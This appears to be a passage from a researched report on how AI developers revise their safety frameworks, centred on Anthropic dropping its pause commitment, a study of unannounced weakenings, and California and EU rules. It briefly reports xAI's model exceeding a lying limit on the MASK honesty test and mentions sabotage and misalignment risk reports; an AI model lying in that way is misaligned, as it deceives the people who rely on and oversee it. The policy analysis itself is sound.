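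In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still called the RSP "a public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models until adequate safeguards were in place. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company was meanwhile loosening some of the supporting rules. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it began using ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

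The March change matters because Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had relied on the dropped rule when he defended the RSP in 2023. He told a critic that by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would have conditions for halting beyond that level. Anthropic withdrew the rule about two months before it reached ASL-3, which fits the prediction that companies weaken promises shortly before those promises take effect. But the same update added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and gave more detail on AI that automates research, so the company had not stopped planning for higher levels.

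### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the main provisions of the old policy with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for the available safeguards | Pause training or delay release, unless the escape clause applies | No general duty to pause; the company explains its decision in a Risk Report |
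| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards, with stricter ones to follow | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that the company has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed; only a higher one remains |
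| Plans for future safeguards | Standards for later levels, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the company proceeds partly because rivals would create most of the danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. Anthropic has therefore dropped the duty to stop but kept the candor that the old escape clause required.

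Version 3.0 also contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, then for as long as Anthropic keeps a significant lead, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors near the frontier can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, it will also delay if necessary to match their safeguards. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

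These conditions are hard to meet. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a safe lead will be scarce. One careless competitor near the frontier is enough to cancel the promise to match careful ones. Anthropic also needs strong evidence before either duty to delay applies, so it can now continue when it is uncertain. Under the old policy, it adopted ASL-3 safeguards without being sure its model needed them.

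Keeping the new promises would also reveal less about the company's priorities. A company with a secure lead loses little by waiting, and a company whose rivals are all careful can expect its own restraint to reduce the danger more, so even a company that cared only moderately about safety might keep these promises.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, in April, it said explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, which it said was also true under version 3.0. This permission doesn't oblige it to pause. Later that month, the company strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

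A change Anthropic made in May to its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify, because it made the test stricter for the model's ability but looser for the harm. In version 3.0, the threshold applied to AI that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the revised wording, the AI must be able to replace the rare specialists such a project would need, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

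The threshold for automated AI research has changed most. In the current version, a model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

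In July Anthropic excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. The company argued that the trend would then probably continue without accelerating. That forecast is reasonable, but the exclusion means AI could do much of the work of building its successors without crossing the threshold. The definition determines when the promise to use a lead for safety applies and when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review.

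The threshold may already have been tested. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP by 19 November. The summary doesn't identify which part, so this is weak evidence that the company had declared a model highly capable.

Anthropic has so far delivered much of what it promised in place of the pause. It published its first Risk Report with the new policy, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. One goal on its roadmap was to build an internal method that finds ways past its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and records that the company finished on 6 October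 2026. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident that it would succeed. But it chooses the goals and judges the results itself, and some goals have been easier. For example, one that it met by April required it only to start ambitious security research projects.

Anthropic has not restored the pause commitment. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July, was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after Amodei announced the training delay. In the announcement, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He gave no threshold or test for that belief.

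### The case for dropping it

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so a company that pauses alone may make things worse. The most careless developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Mowshowitz. He denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

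In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described what it had learned from two and a half years under the policy. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would give the world a clear warning, but it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

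Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it had expected to need their help with some of the later safeguards, particularly protection against the best-equipped state hackers. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that would require such protection. He saw no plausible way to build it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expected that if Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, it would look alarmist and they would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

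Karnofsky does credit the old policy with a partial success. Blocking dangerous biological requests took work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have done it as well without the RSP, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He concluded that a target motivates a company when it is ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 target for resisting misuse was, and that the later targets were so far out of reach that they distorted planning. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral. But he had discussed escape clauses publicly before he joined, and even critics of the change say his position has been consistent.

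### The pressure to call a model safe

Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy pushed staff to declare their models harmless is evidence of how Anthropic responds to pressure. If the company had been ready to pause, its staff would have had much less reason to fear finding that a model was dangerous. They felt this pressure before any model had triggered a pause, because they expected that keeping the promise would require more than the company would willingly do. The admission is more believable because it is embarrassing, but Karnofsky made it while defending a change he wanted.

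The pressure also makes earlier safety findings less reassuring. Suppose a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold, and neutral evaluators would clear 90 percent of models below it and 20 percent of those above it. A model they cleared would have an 18 percent chance of being above the threshold. If pressure led them to clear 98 percent of the models below it and 60 percent of those above it, the chance would rise to 38 percent. The evaluators could produce this result without lying, by clearing models in doubtful cases.

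Anthropic's conduct doesn't show that this happened. In May 2025 it adopted ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, at what it later called a reasonable cost. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which addressed part of what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later it removed the threshold.

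Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to make a written case about misalignment and would not have triggered an automatic pause, so removing it was less convenient than it looks. The higher thresholds would have been a much harder test of the company's honesty, and it changed the policy before reaching them.

Anthropic could instead have responded to the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February, it argued that no well-established organization or procedure existed for reviewing its reports. That objection has weakened since October, when the company gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, but outside evaluators would still face the same ambiguous tests.

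### Whether it was ever a commitment

Many people had understood the promise as binding, partly because Anthropic's staff had described it that way. When the critic complained in 2023 that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

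Critics mainly object that Anthropic could always rewrite the policy. They argue that the written conditions added little, because the company's leaders would pause without a promise if they thought it was a good idea and change the promise if they thought it was a bad one. Some critics compare the promise to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating would help nobody once war had started, but the threat to retaliate can still prevent a war, provided the other side believes it. Similarly, a believable promise to pause might have persuaded rivals or governments to cooperate before the race became so intense. Although a lone pause was unlikely to work in 2026, the promise might still have been useful if everyone had believed it in 2023.

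Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, asked Anthropic whether it had used the promise's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary rules when governments might have accepted stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, answered in a discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces. He agreed that the first RSP and many staff statements had made the commitments seem much more "ironclad" than they now were, and said this showed poor judgment. He also accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but believed the intention had been to make regulation more likely.

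Karnofsky responds that the policy always allowed revisions and that he never expected the details of such a new idea to survive. He has seen few specific accounts of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of a promise. He also denies that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, pointing out that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. Hubinger maintains that he said only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move.

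The year of preparation helps the company's defense because it shows that breaking the promise took considerable effort. It also hurts the defense, because Thomas says that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and the version Anthropic published that May still called the policy a public commitment not to go ahead without safeguards. The board approved the change only shortly before the announcement, so the promise was official policy until then. Even so, a notice that the company was reconsidering it would have been important to a job candidate in late 2025.

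The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old RSP was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz likewise prefers that Anthropic drop a promise openly and in advance rather than change it quietly just before a release. Their complaint is about what outsiders should believe when the company next makes a "commitment", and Thomas's concessions support them on that point.

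### GovAI's change of mind

Like other critics, Williams and Freund at first feared that by dropping the pause commitment, the new policy made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn attention to the danger, and breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny, perhaps even regulation. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but defends the release will probably cause much less alarm.

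They became more favorable after comparing Anthropic's options. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would by its own account have fallen behind and lost influence over safety. If it had instead used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk its models added. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They had also always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the public was losing less protection than it seemed.

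If informed observers never expected Anthropic to pause, removing the commitment did little to increase the danger. But in that case, the commitment was also poor evidence of caution during the years when it helped build the company's reputation.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on rivals. It could have set a minimum budget or number of staff for the roadmap's goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain capability level. Since Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should also have pushed harder for regulation. They worry that other developers will cite the change to justify weakening their own frameworks without copying the Risk Reports. Their more positive view therefore depends on what Anthropic and its rivals do next, and it concerns the quality of the policy more than the company's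 reliability.

### Competition, experience or government

Anthropic stresses competition as its reason for the change, but the old policy already covered part of that problem. If a reckless rival had been about to cross a threshold, Anthropic could have used the policy's escape clause. Instead, it rewrote the policy while acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The rewrite left Anthropic free to cross a threshold first, which the clause did not. Competition can still explain that, because a leader that stops will eventually lose its lead. But falling behind a careful rival would also have hurt Anthropic's business, and its stated reasons don't distinguish that fear from the fear of falling behind a reckless one.

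Experience explains another part of the change, as Anthropic had found that thresholds were harder to measure than it expected and that rigid rules could misdirect effort. It had drawn similar lessons in 2024, when it completed a set of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Thresholds that are hard to measure are a good reason to replace fixed tests with fuller risk assessments, but a weaker reason to remove the duty to stop, because a company unsure whether it has crossed a dangerous line could also stop earlier. Anthropic's case for continuing despite this uncertainty also depended on its belief that pausing alone would achieve little.

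Direct government pressure probably doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the commitment, even though version 3.0 of the RSP appeared three days before the Pentagon's deadline. Anthropic's staff had been discussing the main ideas for more than a year, and the Pentagon wanted changes to the limits on how it could use Claude, which the new RSP did not loosen. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand two days after the release, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had rewritten its safety framework to please the government.

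Government inaction had more influence. Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, and the internal discussions Thomas remembers were under way in the month President Trump returned to office. Hubinger had seen the RSP as a step towards regulation and now says this route has become extremely unlikely. On this account, Anthropic had expected the law to impose similar duties on its rivals before its own became too burdensome. This reason is plausible, though Anthropic helped shape that political climate. Some critics note that Amodei had spent years publicly disparaging the idea of a pause.

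New laws may also have discouraged firm promises, though probably only slightly. California now requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, and the maximum fine is trivial for a company of its size.

The record best fits a mixture of competition and experience. Anthropic had learned what the promise would require, and its leaders were unwilling to do it while others kept going. Karnofsky's long-standing doubts about lone pauses make it more likely that the stated belief was sincere, at least in his case. The timing makes sincerity less likely, since the company acted when it expected to need the promise within two years. The earlier illustrative likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favor of a revenue-led company still seems about right. The episode is much stronger evidence that Anthropic will revise a published promise when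 keeping it would mean giving up a great deal, whatever its reasons.

### OpenAI's condition

OpenAI took a different approach when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

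Critics took OpenAI's clause as a sign that competition would override its safety rules. Anthropic had put a similar condition in a footnote six months earlier. Anthropic's was looser in one respect, since it required only that a rival be about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI's required the rival to have released something. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it. The difference in reception probably has more to do with how prominently each company displayed its condition than with what the conditions allowed.

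A condition stated in advance is more honest, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone better. Suppose one company promises unconditionally to pause but would drop the promise nine times out of ten. Another always keeps its word, but its escape clause excuses it nine times out of ten. Both would pause in one dangerous case out of ten. The second company's customers, staff and regulators can work this out beforehand and make other plans, while those who believed the first company will be badly surprised.

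The advantage depends on whether outsiders can tell when the condition applies. They can see that a rival has released a model, but OpenAI would decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. When METR first promoted responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested a more demanding escape clause. A company using that clause would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to say this, so a company that did would probably believe it.

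OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's current policy also have opposite defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival's conduct gives it a reason to lower them, while Anthropic promises to delay only if its rivals are careful or far behind. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's rule favors caution and Anthropic's favors continuing, although Anthropic has promised to keep its existing safeguards in either case.

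Anthropic could make its position easier to check. Karnofsky has a private document describing the circumstances in which he thinks the company should pause alone, and he has said he may adapt it for publication. He is reluctant to turn it into a commitment because he doubts anyone can specify the right conditions in advance. Publishing it even as a personal forecast would give outsiders something to compare with Anthropic's conduct when those circumstances arise.

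## Measuring changes in the text of safety policies

Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment and defended the decision at length. The same revision altered dozens of other commitments that got far less attention. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often AI companies change their safety frameworks without telling readers what they changed.

Case reports can't answer that question, because critics write about the reversals they notice. Zhu compared whole documents, so the results also cover changes that nobody complained about and changes that made a framework stricter.

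### From two documents to one number

Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve companies, using the Internet Archive for some older copies. Seven of the companies had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Together, these seven had made nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve in full.

Zhu counted individual commitments, defined as statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"), and found 710 in the twelve revisions. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that the older one lacked.

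A change is material if it affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding the commitment is, what the company will disclose, or what must follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material because the company had promised to cover every item, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" is not.

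Finally, Zhu asked what someone would learn by reading only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if that reader would know the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but doesn't give the direction or substance of the change. A change is silent if the account doesn't identify it even that loosely.

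Microsoft's February 2026 revision contains an example of a partial announcement. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the new version requires this only every twelve. Microsoft's changelog describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would learn that the timing had changed but not that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

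The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced, which gives (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67 percent. The lenient rate counts only the 27 that were not announced at all, which gives 27 ÷ 86, or 31 percent.

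### What the companies left out

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. On the strict reading, 252 of these (64 percent) were silent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 69 percent. On the lenient reading, 118 (30 percent) were silent, with an interval of 26 to 35 percent. The readings differ on about a third of all changes, where a company named the part of the framework it had changed but did not say how.

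| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
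| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

A long account can still leave out important changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, much of that on why it had loosened its promises, but never mentioned that it had stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

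Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five other revisions of its RSP. Zhu traced one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries failed to identify two of them. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, possibly because nearly every line of a rewritten document would be marked. Readers therefore lacked a complete record of the changes in the revision where they most needed one.

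The overall rates make the industry look more open than it was because they exclude xAI's 88 material changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for it. If those changes counted as unannounced, the strict rate would rise from 64 to 71 percent. One of them removed the limit on lying in the MASK honesty test, a limit that xAI's coding model had exceeded in 2025. The June 2026 version refers instead to general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was easy for outsiders to check but lasted less than a year, contrary to the prediction that such promises would last longer than vague ones.

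Companies also replace files without changing the version number, so the same version number can refer to different promises. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless corrections, which the rates do not include. But in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones. The new text also changed what would trigger Meta's promise not to release a model.

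### Two changes in wording

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. Under version 3.0, someone must actually have used the AI this way, and the baseline is "historical rates". The company described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

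Suppose that a new model doubles the pace of AI progress from its 2020 to 2024 level. The model would clearly have crossed the threshold under the old wording, but the new wording would let Google DeepMind choose a faster period for comparison and conclude that it had not. The company may have had a good reason to drop the figures, since there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI progress, but outsiders lost one of the few numbers they could have used to hold the company to its policy.

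Another change affected Anthropic's pause commitment 16 months before the company dropped it. The first RSP had required a pause or a delayed release. Version 2.0, in October 2024, let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures instead, if these gave "the same level of assurance". Zhu counts this as a silent weakening because Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention it.

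That judgment is fair for the sentence itself but could mislead on its own, because Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training if a model in training matched one that needed stricter security and the security wasn't ready. Anthropic had therefore narrowed its general promise without abolishing it. A count of individual commitments can miss cases like this, where one passage keeps part of a commitment that was removed from another.

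### More weakening than strengthening

Zhu traced 306 material changes from older commitments, and 230 of them (75 percent, with an interval of 70 to 80) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out. Nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened.

This result doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because the 306 changes exclude 173 new commitments that had no older version to compare with. If the new commitments count as strengthening, about 250 changes made the frameworks stricter and 230 made them looser. Meta added a third of the new commitments (57) in a single revision. Some of the new commitments may also require little of companies, because the count includes statements that a company "may" do something.

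Zhu also does not weight changes by importance, so Microsoft's change to less frequent discussions counts as much as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Fifty-four of the 230 changes also made the commitment stricter in some respect, and Zhu counts all of these mixed changes as weakening. Without them, the share of changes that weakened commitments falls to 70 percent.

Companies were less open about weakening their safety policies than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). The odds that a change was silent were 2.28 (130 to 57) for weakenings and 1.08 (28 to 26) for strengthenings, which gives an odds ratio of 2.12. If the changes were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

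The full counts show that companies were mainly vaguer about weakenings, not much more likely to omit them altogether:

| Type of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) |

On the lenient reading, the odds ratio is only 1.15, which chance could easily explain. On the strict reading, Google DeepMind accounts for much of the difference. It fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings are silent, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.3. The result has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but some of these contain only two or four strengthenings, so a single change could reverse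 the direction in them.

### Divided attention or a better display

Zhu weighs two explanations from the study of organizations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite signs of danger. In a large organization, each specialist sees only part of the work, so nobody sees how many small departures from the rules have accumulated. On this explanation, the staff who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind, theme by theme, and overlook many of the individual promises that changed.

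Structural secrecy fits the large share of partial announcements. A team that set out to make its safeguards "less prescriptive" might sincerely believe that phrase fully describes a dozen separate changes. But this explanation doesn't predict the difference between weakenings and strengthenings, because the team should be about as likely to overlook a promise that became stricter as one that became looser.

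The second explanation, decoupling, does predict this difference in openness. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson, described organizations that present one set of rules to outsiders but work differently. Such an organization has a reason to publicize new safeguards and to be less specific about the ones it has relaxed. Zhu concludes that the difference fits decoupling, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to deceive. The people who write a changelog may simply be proud of the new measures they worked on.

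The evidence for decoupling is modest, because much of it comes from one company and little of it remains on the lenient reading. Companies have also announced some of their most criticized changes. OpenAI listed the clause that lets it adjust safeguards in response to rivals, and Meta stated that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". If companies systematically hid their least defensible decisions, they would probably have hidden these. But they may have expected critics to find such prominent changes anyway, in which case the prediction that companies hide what they can would apply mainly to smaller changes.

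OpenAI's other changes give that idea some support. In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The next version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this. OpenAI also added a footnote saying that versions derived from a model below the "high" threshold would ordinarily need no further safety measures, and left that out of the changelog too.

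Even so, silence is weak evidence about a particular company's priorities. All eight accounts left out or blurred roughly half or more of the changes, so the practice does little to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. How often a company does this could also depend on how rushed its policy team is or how good its lawyers are, rather than on whether it puts safety or revenue first. Silence would be stronger evidence if internal drafts showed that someone had listed a weakening and a manager had removed it.

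### How far to trust the coding

Claude models did most of the initial coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and making one correction. To test the results, Zhu had Claude repeat the whole exercise three times and re-examined all 249 entries on which any of the runs disagreed with the existing codes.

This re-examination and a further review lowered the strict headline rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent, but lowered the lenient one from 53 to 30 percent. Most of the larger drop came from changes that Zhu had first judged silent and later judged partially announced. Deciding whether a phrase such as "refined processes" identifies a change requires interpretation, so the lenient rate deserves less confidence than its narrow interval suggests.

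Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but less well on whether a company had announced it. Krippendorff's alpha for that last question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Using the models' codes instead of Zhu's would have lowered the strict rate in the sample from 58 percent to between 52 and 55 percent.

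Zhu was the only person involved in coding the documents, and also held the hypothesis, designed the rules and settled the disputes. The models all came from Anthropic and could share blind spots. Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that using its models favored the company, but a team of human coders could easily check, because Zhu has published the documents, the codes and the instructions.

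The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat each change as independent evidence even though one team usually writes the account of an entire revision. The results also depend on how changes are counted. If a single edit loosens five related promises and the changelog is vague, the edit counts as five silent changes. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent.

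Without figures from other industries, nobody can say whether these rates are unusual. Banks or drugmakers might do no better when they revise their voluntary policies. A company may also change the text without changing its conduct, and whether companies obey their frameworks is a separate question.

### Weakening without reasons

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI looked at whether companies explained changes to their safety policies as well as reporting them. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the group would have scored 54 percent.

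Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both lost points on some criteria. Between February and August 2025, xAI withdrew a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies to a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had written that its safety case, a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, "will be updated" as testing continued. In version 3.0, this became "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

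These changes make later failures harder to detect. If xAI promises to call the police and doesn't, it has broken its word, but a company that says it "may" call them can stay silent without contradicting itself. Similarly, a journalist can ask whether a named council approved a model, but not whether an unnamed "function" did. Discretionary wording therefore reduces the number of reversals that outsiders will see, even if the company's conduct doesn't improve.

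Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company. They don't conclude that safety declined, because a company may simplify its public document while improving its internal procedures, or correct a badly designed promise. If the company doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't tell whether it did one of these things or weakened its commitment to safety. An updated version of the paper contrasts these changes with version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, for which the company published detailed reasoning.

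Zhu's figures qualify that praise. Anthropic explained its main decision unusually well, but it did not identify, or only partly identified, 58 of 86 changes. Readers could debate whether the company should have dropped the pause commitment but had little chance to debate the smaller losses. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is also for a policy it has since replaced, so the score does not cover the company's current promises.

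### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers that build the largest models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification" or require a list of changes.

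A company can therefore weaken almost any promise legally, as long as it publishes the new version with a reason and follows it from then on. Microsoft cited "regulatory obligations" when it replaced a six-month interval with the twelve months that regulators require. This shows how a stated reason can conceal a change, and how a legal minimum can lead a company to relax a stricter promise.

The law bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. It isn't clear that a changelog that omits a change counts as such a statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which came six months after the law took effect. If the law covers xAI and the revision was material, the company had to publish a justification.

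The European Union asks for more in some respects. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires companies to include a changelog with every framework update, describing "how and why" they changed the framework. They must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving an update.

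Unlike California's law, the EU code also limits how weak a framework may become. Companies must keep it "state-of-the-art" and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The AI Office could use these rules to object to the content of a revision, whereas California mainly requires companies to publish and follow whatever they write.

The public benefits less than regulators do. Companies need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can also leave out sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore give the AI Office a complete changelog without making it public.

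The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. That is too recent to have affected most of the revisions in Zhu's study.

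Companies have not become more open since California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it. There are too few revisions to conclude that the law made companies less open, but there is also no sign that requiring a justification helped.

### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic keeps its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from the RSP. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (19 December 2025), Anthropic said that the new document would serve as its framework under the California law and that the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". It also praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified.

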